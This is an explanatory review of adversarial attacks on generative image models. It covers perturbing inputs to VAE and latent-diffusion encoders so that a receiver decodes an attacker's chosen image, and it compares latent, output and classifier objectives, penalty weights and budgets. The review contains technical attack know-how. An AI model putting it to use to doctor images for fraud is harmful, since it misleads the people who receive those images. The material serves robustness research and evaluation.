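# Perturbation size and attack success in adversarial examples for generative models

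## Generative models, adversarial inputs and the two distances that matter

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model produce the wrong output, though the input still looks ordinary to a person. Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, which assign labels such as "panda" to pictures. Generative models, which produce pictures, sound or text, are open to the same kind of attack. An attacker can slightly alter a picture of one thing so that the model produces a picture of something else. How much the output changes depends on how much the attacker changes the input, so researchers measure these attacks by comparing the two changes.

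*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a situation in which such an attack would benefit the attacker. Two people exchange pictures over a network. To save bandwidth, they share a model that compresses each picture to a short list of numbers, which the sender transmits and the receiver uses to rebuild the picture. The attacker cannot alter those numbers but has a copy of the model, and posts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture and passes it on, but the receiver sees a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The same attack also works when the compressed data is stored for later use, for instance in a surveillance system that stores compressed video and analyses it later.

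Compression by neural network was a research proposal when Kos and colleagues wrote, but it is now an international standard. The JPEG committee published the first version of JPEG AI in 2025 and lists cloud storage and visual surveillance among the standard's intended uses.

### Encoder, latent code and decoder

The shared model in this scenario is an autoencoder, which has two neural networks: an encoder that turns a picture x into a latent code z, and a decoder that turns z back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Because the code is much shorter than the picture, the encoder has to keep the information needed to rebuild the picture and drop the rest. Kos and colleagues used 50 numbers to code a 784-pixel handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, and 2,048 numbers to code a colour photograph of a face with 12,288 pixel values.

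An attacker can exploit this bottleneck because the decoder receives only the code. If the altered kitten image has the code of a bank request, the receiver gets a bank request, regardless of what the sender saw.

The attacks in the early literature mostly target the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. This distribution is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the encoder supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each position in the code. To obtain a code, the model draws a random number n from a standard Gaussian and computes z = μ + σn. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, one can still calculate how a small change in the picture would change the code.

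Training a VAE also involves a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed reference distribution called the prior. KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two coincide and grows as they part. With Gaussian codes and a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each position in the code contributes

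½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

so a position with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, while moving the mean to 2 costs 2. The penalty discourages the encoder from scattering its codes far apart. In a well-trained VAE, similar codes then decode to similar pictures.

KL divergence is also used in the attack itself. The encoder returns a distribution, so measuring how close the doctored kitten's code is to the bank request's means comparing two distributions. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) found that KL divergence worked better for this comparison than a plain distance.

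Random sampling makes results harder to measure because the same input gives a slightly different output on each run. Tabacof and colleagues took 100 samples for each data point and reported the average. Kos and colleagues decoded the mean μ instead of a random sample, having checked separately that sampling made little visible difference on most examples. The two studies therefore measured their results differently, even where their attacks look alike.

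### Where latent diffusion models use an encoder

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Doing this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, since a 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved this process into a latent space. They first trained an autoencoder, in one version with a slight KL penalty like that of a VAE, and then trained a separate network to remove noise from its codes. To generate a picture, the second network produces a clean code and the decoder turns it into an image in a single pass.

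The encoder is used when the user supplies a picture, for example to edit it, but not when the user types only a text prompt. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), editing systems such as Qwen-Image and Seedream 4.0 encode the source picture with a VAE and place the resulting code alongside the noisy code that the network is cleaning up. A doctored picture therefore enters these systems through the encoder, much as the kitten enters the compression model.

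The parallel has limits. Qwen-Image also passes the source picture through a vision-language model, so an attack on the VAE's code affects only part of the generator's input. The survey still describes the VAE as the dominant approach for diffusion models, but some recent systems use other kinds of encoder or work directly on pixels. Measurements on a VAE are therefore relevant to many image generators, but may not apply to all of them.

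### Perturbations, norms and what the attacker knows

The change that the attacker adds to the picture is the perturbation, δ, and the adversarial input is x + δ. The size of δ is the input distortion. There are several ways to measure it, and two of them account for most published results:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. It grows with the size of each change and with the number of changes.
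- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, however many other values the attacker has altered.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 (about 0.03) gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 13.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures, so this change is much larger than the first under L∞ but much smaller under L2.

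L2 distances must also be compared with care when the images differ in size, because a larger image has more values over which to spread the change. In experiments by Kos and colleagues, one attack changed MNIST digits by an average L2 distance of 2.96 and face photographs by 9.78, about three times as much. But the typical change per value was smaller for the faces, at 0.088 against 0.105 for the digits.

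In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a particular output, such as the bank request. An untargeted attack only has to damage the output, so it succeeds if the receiver gets an unrecognisable smear instead of a kitten. Targeted attacks are harder because most ways of ruining a picture do not produce the chosen output.

What an attacker can achieve also depends on their access to the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, so the attacker can compute gradients. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the attacker's objective would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the favourable direction, recomputes the gradient and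 repeats. Kos and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of this in their MNIST experiments. The gradient's guidance matters a great deal, because when they added random noise of the same magnitude as their adversarial noise to the digits, the reconstructions did not change in any significant way.

A black-box attacker can only observe a model's outputs. Wiyatno and colleagues consider this the more realistic assumption in general, but recommend white-box tests to measure a model's worst-case performance. The white-box assumption is plausible for image generators because most open ones inherit a publicly available VAE, as *Mage-Flow* (2026) notes. Anyone can download the VAE's encoder and compute its gradients.

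### Why success is a matter of degree

An attack on a classifier either changes the label, for example from "panda" to "gibbon", or fails. An evaluator can count the share of images whose labels change under a given limit on input distortion. The evaluator can also look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label and use its size as a measure of the model's robustness.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but a reconstruction has no label to change. As the attacker increases the perturbation, the receiver's image of a kitten may blur, then show traces of lettering, then become a bank request that a trusting person might act on, and nothing in the model marks the point at which the attack has worked. Tabacof and colleagues write that for autoencoders there is "no longer a binary criterion for success".

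An experiment by Kos and colleagues suggests caution in using a classifier to decide whether an attack on a generative model succeeded. They attached a digit classifier to the model's latent code and altered MNIST images to make the classifier read them as a 4, which worked for every image. But when the decoder rebuilt the pictures and the classifier judged the rebuilt versions, none counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. The classifier had been much easier to fool than the decoder, so its label for the code was a poor guide to what a receiver would see. Judging the rebuilt picture is better, though it still reduces a blurred, half-formed digit to a pass or a fail.

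Reporting a distance is more informative. For a targeted attack, this is the target mismatch, the distance between the model's output and the picture the attacker wanted. It will rarely reach zero, because an autoencoder reproduces even the genuine bank request imperfectly. For an untargeted attack, it is the output damage, the distance between the output and what the model should have produced.

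Target mismatch means little without the input distortion beside it, because an attacker who can change the input without limit can always succeed. If the attacker replaces the kitten with the bank request itself, the receiver gets a bank request, but the model has worked correctly. If the attacker leaves the kitten untouched, the input distortion is zero and the receiver gets a kitten. Every real attack falls between these two cases, and it is easy to drift towards the first without noticing. In one set of twelve house-number images that Kos and colleagues steered towards the digit 0, eleven decoded as zeros. But two of the twelve altered inputs already looked like zeros to a human viewer, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

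Compression is one case where attack success still has a sharp criterion. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) searched for altered pictures whose compressed file matches that of a different picture bit for bit. Such a match does not show how much the input changed, and the answer depends partly on the measure used. With one compression model at its lowest quality setting, every attempt on face photographs produced a match, but the altered pictures were far from the originals, at an average per-pixel L2 distance of 0.62, compared with 0.88 from the targets. The change looks smaller on a score designed to track perceived similarity, where 1 means identical. Averaged over all attempts on the same model, successful or not, the altered pictures scored 0.75 for likeness to the original and 0.14 for likeness to the target.

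Model builders want this measurement so they can compare designs. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024), for example, tested ten learned compression models by how far attacks shifted standard measures of image quality. Auditors need it to check whether a claim of robustness holds at a stated perturbation size. Some image owners add perturbations to their own pictures to stop latent diffusion models from imitating them, which is the aim of *VOID* (2026), and they want to know the smallest perturbation that works.

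Attackers can balance the two distances with a penalty weight, λ (Tabacof and colleagues write C), which multiplies input distortion in the quantity that the attack minimises. A large λ keeps the kitten almost unchanged, while a small one lets it move closer to the bank request. Attackers can instead set a perturbation budget, ε, which is a hard limit on input distortion, such as a change of at most 8/255 to any pixel value. All perturbations within the budget are equally acceptable, and the attacker looks for the one that brings the output closest to the target or, in an untargeted attack, does the most damage.

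## Choosing what the attack matches: the output, the latent code or a class label

Whether the attacker uses a penalty weight or a budget, the computer also needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. The attacker in the kitten scenario can take that number from the picture the receiver sees, from the code the sender transmits, or from the label that a classifier gives to the code. Kos and colleagues tried all three in 2017. Each of their attacks looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

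λ‖δ‖ + M(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation and M measures how far the attack still has to go. The attacks differ only in M.

### The three objectives

For the classifier attack, Kos and colleagues froze the trained autoencoder and trained a small extra network to read the digit from the latent code. M is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability this network gives the attacker's target label. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. This turns the problem into an attack on a classifier, for which many methods already existed. The attacker needs labelled examples of at least two classes and time to train the extra network. Each optimisation step uses the encoder and the small classifier but not the decoder.

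In the output attack, the attacker passes the target picture through the autoencoder once and keeps the reconstruction, which is a picture the decoder can produce. At every step, the attacker encodes and decodes the doctored picture and compares the result with the stored reconstruction. For this comparison, Kos and colleagues adapted the VAE's training loss, keeping the KL penalty but changing the reconstruction term to measure the distance to the stored reconstruction. Each step takes more computation than in the other two attacks because the gradient has to be computed through both the decoder and the encoder.

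In the latent attack, the attacker encodes the target picture once to obtain its code z_t, and M is the L2 distance between z_t and the code of x + δ. The attacker doesn't need the decoder until the optimisation is over. The attacker can also use the mean of many pictures' codes as the target. For instance, the mean code of many thin-stroked zeros gives a target for a thin-stroked zero even if no single picture looks quite right.

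Tabacof and colleagues had built much the same latent attack in 2016. They used L2 distance for ordinary autoencoders and KL divergence for VAEs. Unlike an L2 distance between the two means, KL divergence takes the standard deviations into account. With Gaussian codes, each position contributes

ln(σ_t/σ_a) + (σ_a² + (μ_a − μ_t)²) / (2σ_t²) − ½,

where the subscript a marks the doctored picture and t the target. Suppose the means are 0.5 apart and the two standard deviations are equal. If both are 1, the position contributes 0.125. If both are 0.1, it contributes 12.5, because the gap is now large compared with the random noise that the VAE adds to the code anyway. L2 distance treats the two cases alike. The standard deviations mattered more to Tabacof's team, which decoded random samples, than to Kos's, which decoded the mean.

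Attacking the bottleneck is convenient because the code is short and matching the target's code, z_t, is enough to produce the target's reconstruction. In the MNIST model of Tabacof and colleagues, the code had 20 dimensions and the output had 784 pixels. But attacks rarely match the code exactly, and the distance between codes is then only a proxy for the distance between pictures. If the decoder is much more sensitive in some directions than in others, two codes equally far from z_t can decode to pictures of very different quality.

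### The 2017 experiments

Kos and colleagues reported their main results on VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained together with a second network that is trained to distinguish their outputs from real pictures. This makes the reconstructions sharper. The table gives each attack's average distortion and the time it took to produce 1,000 adversarial examples, for the MNIST digits and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

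| Attack | MNIST, mean L2 distortion | MNIST, seconds | SVHN, mean L2 distortion | SVHN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

The output attack took three to four times as long as the latent attack because of the decoder. The distortion figures are harder to interpret, since a small perturbation is a good result only if the attack succeeded.

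To count successes automatically, Kos and colleagues gave the extra classifier a second job. They decoded the doctored picture, encoded the result again, and had the classifier label the new code. They then calculated two rates:

- The success rate ignoring the target is the share of pictures whose new label differs from the true digit.
- The success rate including the target is the share whose new label is the digit the attacker wanted.

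Pictures that already showed the target digit do not count. When the classifier attack tried to turn sevens into zeros, for example, the rates were 80% and 66%, so some of the sevens had turned into a digit other than 0.

On MNIST, with 0 as the target, the latent and output attacks always turned the other digits into 0s. The classifier attack succeeded between 29% and 90% of the time, depending on the starting digit, even though it fooled the classifier almost every time, as it also did when the target was 4.

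The gap arises because the classifier and the decoder are separate networks that take the same code as input. The classifier assigns a label to every possible code, including codes unlike any in its training data. To fool it, the attack only has to push the code across a decision boundary, and the objective doesn't require that code to decode to a good 4. Kos and colleagues observed that the classifier sometimes confidently labelled unusual codes that the decoder could not turn into a plausible picture. A code that has only just crossed the boundary may also decode to much the same picture as before.

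The choice of target also affects the success rate. The latent attack's targeted success rate was zero from every starting digit when it aimed at the code of one randomly chosen 8, but between 12% and 100% when it aimed at the average code of all the 8s in the training set. Perhaps the classifier misread the model's reconstruction of that particular 8, in which case the zeros are due more to the scoring than to the attack.

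One of the MNIST comparisons is unreliable. Kos and colleagues report that the latent and output attacks gave identical results when aimed at the same images, and their two tables match to two decimal places for all 90 pairs of digits. Two different objectives are unlikely to produce such a match, so one table is probably a copy of the other. They also report separate figures for the output attack, which differ from these but still support the weaker claim that both attacks work well on MNIST.

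On SVHN, the latent attack succeeded far more often than the output attack. Judging 100 reconstructions by eye, with a picture of a 0 as the target, Kos and colleagues found about 85 convincing zeros from the latent attack and only about 5 from the output attack. By automatic scoring for target 0, the latent attack succeeded in 48% to 71% of cases, depending on the starting digit, and the output attack in at most 6%. But the latent attack also distorted the inputs more, at 2.80 against 2.36, so part of its lead may come from the larger perturbations. The classifier attack had the lowest distortion of the three only because it failed, as the team could not find a penalty weight that made it effective on SVHN.

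The ranking reversed on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Faces have no natural classes, so Kos and colleagues left out the classifier attack and judged the other two by eye. They preferred the output attack's results, which also needed less distortion (8.98 on average, against 9.78). Their summary that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results" holds for the digits but not for the faces. All these results date from 2017 and come from pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so they are better evidence that the ranking can change than of which attack would work best on a current model.

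### Why output attacks failed for one team and worked for others

Tabacof and colleagues turned to the latent code because their attacks on the output had failed. Minimising the distance between the output and the target only made the reconstruction blurrier. They gave no details of the attempt, but Kos and colleagues said it sounded similar to their own output attack, which they had found very successful.

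Two members of the 2016 team later got output attacks to work. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) tested attacks on both the latent code and the output of several models, using MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Neither kind of attack reproduced a target well without visibly changing the input, but on ordinary VAEs the output attack came about as close to the target as the latent attack, so the 2016 failure was not inherent in output attacks.

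The 2018 experiments also rule out some explanations for it. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measured plain L2 distance to the target picture itself, and their models had no second network to sharpen the output. An output attack can therefore work without the VAE loss that Kos's team used, without a stored reconstruction as the target, and without a VAE-GAN. Using a VAE-GAN doesn't guarantee success either, given the 5 zeros out of 100 on SVHN.

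Later work makes that SVHN result look less decisive. Kos and colleagues used the same penalty weight for both attacks, but one attack minimizes a distance between codes and the other a loss on pictures. These are on different scales, so the same weight restrains the two attacks to different degrees. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tried 51 weights for every pair of pictures, and on SVHN the two attacks did about equally well against both of their ordinary VAEs.

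The optimiser is the most likely explanation of the 2016 failure, though the evidence is indirect. Kos and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method as well as their 1,000-round optimisation. This method changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction given by its gradient. With the output objective, it changed the class of none of 100 digits on the VAE and two on the VAE-GAN, even though the attack was untargeted and any other digit would have counted. An objective that works with a long optimisation can therefore appear to fail with a weak one. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an iterative method that also estimates how the gradient is changing and keeps pixels within their valid range.

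A long optimisation can also stall. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to layers that shrink changes in certain directions almost to zero. In an output attack, the gradient is a product of terms that includes the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives describing how the output responds to small changes in the code. If the decoder contains such a layer, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through it, and the optimiser has almost no gradient to follow even when a better perturbation exists. A latent attack bypasses the decoder, but similar layers in the encoder can still slow it down.

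This could account for the blur, but the experiments do not test it directly. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found gradients clustered near zero in the two autoencoders with the most severe problem. Decoding with those models took so much computation that the latent attack was the only standard attack they ran on them. They ran output attacks on three models with milder problems, and the output attack was the strongest standard method on one of these.

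The loss affects how strong an output attack is, even if it does not decide whether one can work. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested attacks on the autoencoders of current diffusion models. An untargeted output attack was stronger than a latent attack with the same budget when it used a learned measure of perceived similarity, but considerably weaker when it used mean squared error.

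### Why an untargeted latent attack needs a limit

An attacker who only wants to ruin the picture can turn the latent objective round and push the code as far as possible from where it started. The quantity to minimise is then

λ‖δ‖ − ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖,

where E is the encoder. Kos and colleagues tried this and found that it normally failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example.

This objective can fall without limit. In the targeted attack, the distortion and the distance to the target code are never negative, so their weighted sum cannot fall below zero. Here the distance from the original code is subtracted, and it can keep growing. Suppose that moving the picture by a distance r moves the code by 3r. The objective is then (λ − 3)r. With λ = 5 it is lowest at r = 0, so the attack does nothing. With λ = 1 it equals −2r, which keeps falling as r grows. No value of λ favours a perturbation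 of moderate size.

Real encoders are more complicated, but many consist of piecewise linear parts, which become linear along any straight line far enough from the original input. Keeping pixels within their valid range makes the perturbation finite, but it can still be huge. In the example, a penalty on r² would give a finite answer, r = 3/(2λ), because the penalty eventually grows faster than the distance between the codes.

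A fixed budget solves the problem more directly. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues define the untargeted latent attack as a search, among all pictures within a set distance of the original, for the one whose code is furthest from the original's code. The search area is limited, so a furthest code exists. Their untargeted output attack works the same way but compares reconstructions instead of codes.

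### Three kinds of "latent-space attack"

The attacks described so far alter a picture to change its latent code. Other researchers use the name "latent-space attack", or a similar one, for two other procedures, and their results do not measure the same trade-off.

An attacker who can intercept the transmission between sender and receiver can alter the code instead of the picture. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) did this with photographs of faces in *LatentPoison*. They learned a single change to the code that makes the decoder add or remove a smile on almost any face. In one version of the attack, a classifier gave the added smiles an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of faces that were already smiling. They pointed out that such unusually high confidence could reveal the attack.

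Lu and Chen (2023) called *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* the first study of this kind of robustness, though *LatentPoison* had altered codes six years earlier. Their paper added a systematic measurement of how far the output degrades under a fixed limit on the change to the code. Their untargeted attack searches within a distance ε of the original code for the one whose decoded picture differs most from the original reconstruction. In a targeted version on MNIST, with 10-number codes, they aimed for an entirely black picture and nearly reached it at ε = 1. That target is fairly easy, since most of an MNIST picture is already black. They also found deterministic autoencoders slightly more robust than VAEs to changes in the code, but the difference almost vanished on CelebA.

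In these experiments ε is a distance between codes, which cannot be converted into a distance between pictures without knowing how the encoder behaves. A model whose decoder is sensitive to changes in the code may still be hard to attack through the picture if its encoder barely changes the code when the picture changes. The scale of the codes also differs between models, so the same ε can be a large change for one model and a small change for another.

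In the remaining kind of attack, the attacker uses the generative model to fool an image classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes a picture with the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion, then adjusts the latent code until the decoded picture misleads a classifier, with a penalty for any pixel that differs from the original by more than 16/255. Changes made through the decoder tend to be smooth and spread out, and Shaar and colleagues argue that this helps them mislead classifiers other than the one used to craft them. Pictures crafted against one classifier fooled nine classifiers, including that one, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier method.

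The names do not reliably distinguish the two procedures. Upadhyay (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, changes the codes of a VAE to produce pictures that fool classifiers. Despite the title, this has more in common with the 2026 attack than with *LatentPoison*, which attacks the receiver's picture. A high success rate in this line of work is evidence that the classifiers are weak, but it does not show how much a doctored input could distort a VAE's own reconstruction.

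## Setting the attack's strength: a penalty weight or a fixed budget

Once the attacker has chosen what the doctored picture should match, the attack still needs a rule for how much distortion to use. The attacker can put a price on distortion:

minimise M(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖.

Or the attacker can set a limit:

minimise M(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here M is again the mismatch loss, λ the penalty weight and ε the budget. Both forms are also standard in attacks on classifiers. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents both for an untargeted attack, in which the attacker raises the classifier's loss instead of lowering a mismatch.

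### How the two problems correspond

The lowest mismatch an attacker can reach, plotted against the amount of distortion, forms a curve. A budget selects the point on this curve at a given distortion. A penalty weight λ selects the point where mismatch plus λ times distortion is smallest. If the curve is smooth, its slope at that point is −λ, because a little more distortion would lower the mismatch by as much as it would raise the penalty. Raising λ moves the attack to a steeper part of the curve, where there is less distortion.

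A sweep over λ reaches every point on the curve only if the curve is convex, meaning that it sags below a straight line between any two of its points. Where the curve bulges upwards, at least one end of the bulge has a lower sum than any point between the ends, whatever the value of λ, so the attack jumps from one end to the other as λ rises. A sweep over ε leaves no such gap, because the attacker looks for the lowest mismatch at each level of distortion.

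Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which a penalty can reach only the two ends of the trade-off curve. They write about training neural networks under constraints, but the mathematics is the same for attacks. Let mismatch be cos θ and distortion be sin θ, with θ running from 0 to π/2, so that the curve is a quarter circle. With a distortion budget of 0.6, the lowest mismatch is 0.8, and the slope there is −0.75. If the attacker sets λ to 0.75 to match that slope, the sum to be minimized is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25 at that point, which is the highest value on the curve. The sum is 1 with no distortion and 0.75 with full distortion. Every λ below 1 leads to full distortion, and every λ above 1 leads to none.

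An optimiser that follows the gradient from the unaltered picture can do even worse. The quarter circle is flat at zero distortion, so a small first step adds to the penalty but barely lowers the mismatch. The optimiser therefore stays at zero distortion for any λ above zero, even when full distortion would give a lower sum.

The slope of −λ also applies only to the loss that the attacker optimises, which in a latent attack is a distance between codes. Researchers usually plot the distance between pictures instead. Because the decoder turns codes into pictures, the slope of the plotted curve need not be −λ, and that curve may be convex where the curve for the codes is not.

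### An example with one number

Suppose an encoder takes a single number and doubles it, and the target code is 6 above the current code. A perturbation δ moves the code by 2δ and leaves a gap of 6 − 2δ, so δ = 3 reaches the target exactly.

Suppose first that the attacker squares both terms and minimises (6 − 2δ)² + λδ². Setting the derivative to zero gives

−4(6 − 2δ) + 2λδ = 0, so δ = 12/(4 + λ).

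With λ = 0, the perturbation is 3 and the gap is 0. With λ = 4, the perturbation is 1.5 and the gap is 3. With λ = 12, the perturbation is 0.75 and the gap is 4.5. The attack still changes the input a little, however large λ becomes.

Now suppose the attacker squares the mismatch but not the distortion, and minimises (6 − 2δ)² + λ|δ|. The solution is δ = 3 − λ/8, which falls steadily as λ grows and reaches zero at λ = 24. For larger λ, δ stays at zero and the input is unchanged.

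If the attacker squares neither term, as in the latent attack of Kos and colleagues, the objective is |6 − 2δ| + λ|δ|. Between δ = 0 and δ = 3 this equals 6 + (λ − 2)δ. When λ is below 2, the sum is smallest at δ = 3, where the attack reaches its target. When λ is above 2, it is smallest at δ = 0, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. At λ = 2 every perturbation from 0 to 3 gives the same sum, and the one the optimiser returns depends on where it started. Real encoders are more sensitive in some directions than in others, so the attack's strength usually changes more gradually with λ.

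| Objective | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms squared | δ = 2.4, gap 1.2 | δ = 1.5, gap 3 | δ = 0.75, gap 4.5 |
| Only the mismatch squared | δ = 2.875, gap 0.25 | δ = 2.5, gap 1 | δ = 1.5, gap 3 |
| Neither term squared | δ = 3, gap 0 | δ = 0, gap 6 | δ = 0, gap 6 |

All these results lie on the same line, gap = 6 − 2δ. The model is equally vulnerable in every row, yet λ = 12 can produce a small perturbation, a moderate one or none. A budget of 1.5 leaves a gap of 3 in every case, since squaring the gap does not change which perturbation minimizes it.

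The right λ also depends on the units of the pixel values, so, as Ramirez and colleagues write, "a coefficient has no meaning on its own". If a researcher stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, an unsquared distortion becomes 255 times larger and a squared one 65,025 times larger, and λ has to shrink by the same factor to produce the same attack.

### The weights in published attacks

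The weights that Kos and colleagues chose do not, on their own, show which attack was most tightly constrained. On MNIST they set λ to 0.001 for the classifier attack and to 1.0 for the output and latent attacks. Despite the thousandfold difference, the three attacks changed the digits by similar amounts on average. For the latent attack on SVHN they used λ = 10, ten times the MNIST value, yet the average distortion was almost the same. On CelebA they tried values from 0.1 to 0.75 and reported the latent attack at 0.5 and the output attack at 0.75.

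For the classifier attack on SVHN, they settled on a penalty weight of 10⁻⁵. At that weight, the penalty for the average perturbation was less than 0.00002, so it barely limited distortion, but the attack still failed.

Experiments on ordinary classifiers suggest one way this can happen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven losses for making a classifier assign a chosen label. Their constant c multiplies the loss instead of the distortion, so it corresponds to 1/λ. For two of the losses, they found no constant that worked well for a whole run. The gradient of one was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original picture. c had to be enormous to change the picture at all, but once the gradient grew, the same c left the distortion term with almost no effect. With the other loss, the average c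 was a million, equivalent to λ = 10⁻⁶. A fixed c can therefore be too small at the start of a run and too large at the end. Kos and colleagues did not report the gradients, so it is unknown whether this also explains the failure on SVHN.

### Letting the computer find the weight

Attackers of classifiers seldom have to choose the weight by hand. They usually want the smallest perturbation that produces a given label, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the penalty form to approximate it. The penalised problem is solved repeatedly to find the best weight. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, which it is not for neural networks.

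Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, specified the search as a bisection. Their constant C multiplies the classifier's loss, so a larger C makes a stronger attack.

1. Start with a tiny C and double it until the attack produces the target label. This C is the upper end of the search range. The lower end is C = 0, where the attack does nothing.
2. Run the attack with C halfway between the two ends.
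3. If it produces the target label, make this C the new upper end and save the perturbation. If it fails, make this C the new lower end.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the ends almost meet, then return the last perturbation saved.

To save time, each attempt starts from the best perturbation found so far.

Carlini and Wagner tested how well the smallest successful constant c works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could find with any constant, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. When they varied c on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but used more distortion than necessary. The search takes a lot of computation, though. They ran 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps, or 200,000 steps for a single picture.

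Anyone comparing papers has to check which term the constant C multiplies. In Tabacof and Valle's 2015 paper, it multiplies the classifier's loss, but in the 2016 paper on autoencoders by Tabacof and colleagues, it multiplies the distortion. The 2016 paper still describes bisection as finding the smallest constant that leads to success, which fits the 2015 formula. When C multiplies the distortion, bisection should look for the largest such constant. Szegedy and colleagues' paper has the same slip.

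### When there is no yes-or-no test

Step 3 of the bisection uses the classifier's label to decide which half of the range to keep. An autoencoder doesn't produce a label, so the evaluator can instead count an attack as successful when the target mismatch falls below a threshold. The search then works, but its result depends on the threshold, so the evaluator has to report both.

An evaluator can also use bisection to seek a desired perturbation size rather than a successful attack. Raising λ never increases the distortion when the solutions are exact, so the evaluator can adjust λ towards that size. Ramirez and colleagues describe a similar search by researchers who wanted a network with half its weights set to zero. The researchers needed two runs to bracket the right coefficient and five more to find it, while a method that handled the constraint directly needed only one. The search fails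 where the curve bulges upwards. In the one-number example with neither term squared, only λ = 2 can give a perturbation of 1.5, and that λ allows every other value too.

Tabacof and colleagues considered a hard limit before settling on a penalty. Earlier attacks on classifiers had kept the L∞ norm of the change so small that people could not see the change. One of these attacks, by Sabour and colleagues, resembles a latent attack. Wiyatno and colleagues describe it as bringing a classifier's internal representation of one picture close to that of another within a fixed L∞ budget. When Sabour and colleagues converted these representations back into pictures, the results resembled the target. On autoencoders, however, Tabacof and colleagues found the imperceptibility limit "too restrictive" because the reconstructions looked too different from the target. They ran their attack with a range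 of values for the penalty weight C.

Their objection is to a very small ε, not to budgets in general. A large enough C would have restrained the attack just as much, and a larger ε would have let it get closer to the target. But the objection does show the risk of reusing a budget from work on classifiers, where an invisible change is often enough to flip a label.

### Solving the problem within pixel limits

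Even an attack with no budget must keep every pixel value of x + δ between black and white. Optimisation researchers call these hard lower and upper bounds box constraints.

L-BFGS-B, which Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used, accepts such bounds directly and usually converges in fewer steps than plain gradient descent. Tabacof and Valle limited it to 150 iterations. They considered the computation manageable because an attack adjusts only the pixel values, 784 on MNIST and 146,523 in their largest images, while training a network can involve hundreds of millions of weights.

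An L∞ budget lets each pixel move by at most ε in either direction. This is a set of bounds on individual pixels, so L-BFGS-B can enforce it without a penalty. An L2 budget limits all the pixels jointly, which simple bounds cannot express. The robustness-testing toolbox described in *Foolbox* (2017) includes an attack that uses SLSQP, an algorithm that accepts more general constraints. The attack minimises the distortion with the classifier's label as a constraint, so it does not need to search over λ.

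Kos and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser common in training neural networks, which adapts the step size for each pixel to the gradients it has met so far. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam reached solutions of the same quality as gradient descent with or without momentum, but much sooner. Adam does not enforce bounds, so they tried three ways of adding them:

- Clip the picture to the valid range after every step. This can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the picture is no longer where the optimiser left it.
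- Clip the picture only inside the objective. A pixel can then drift far outside the range, where its gradient is zero and nothing pulls it back.
- Replace each pixel value with ½(tanh w + 1) and optimise w. The result lies between 0 and 1 for any w.

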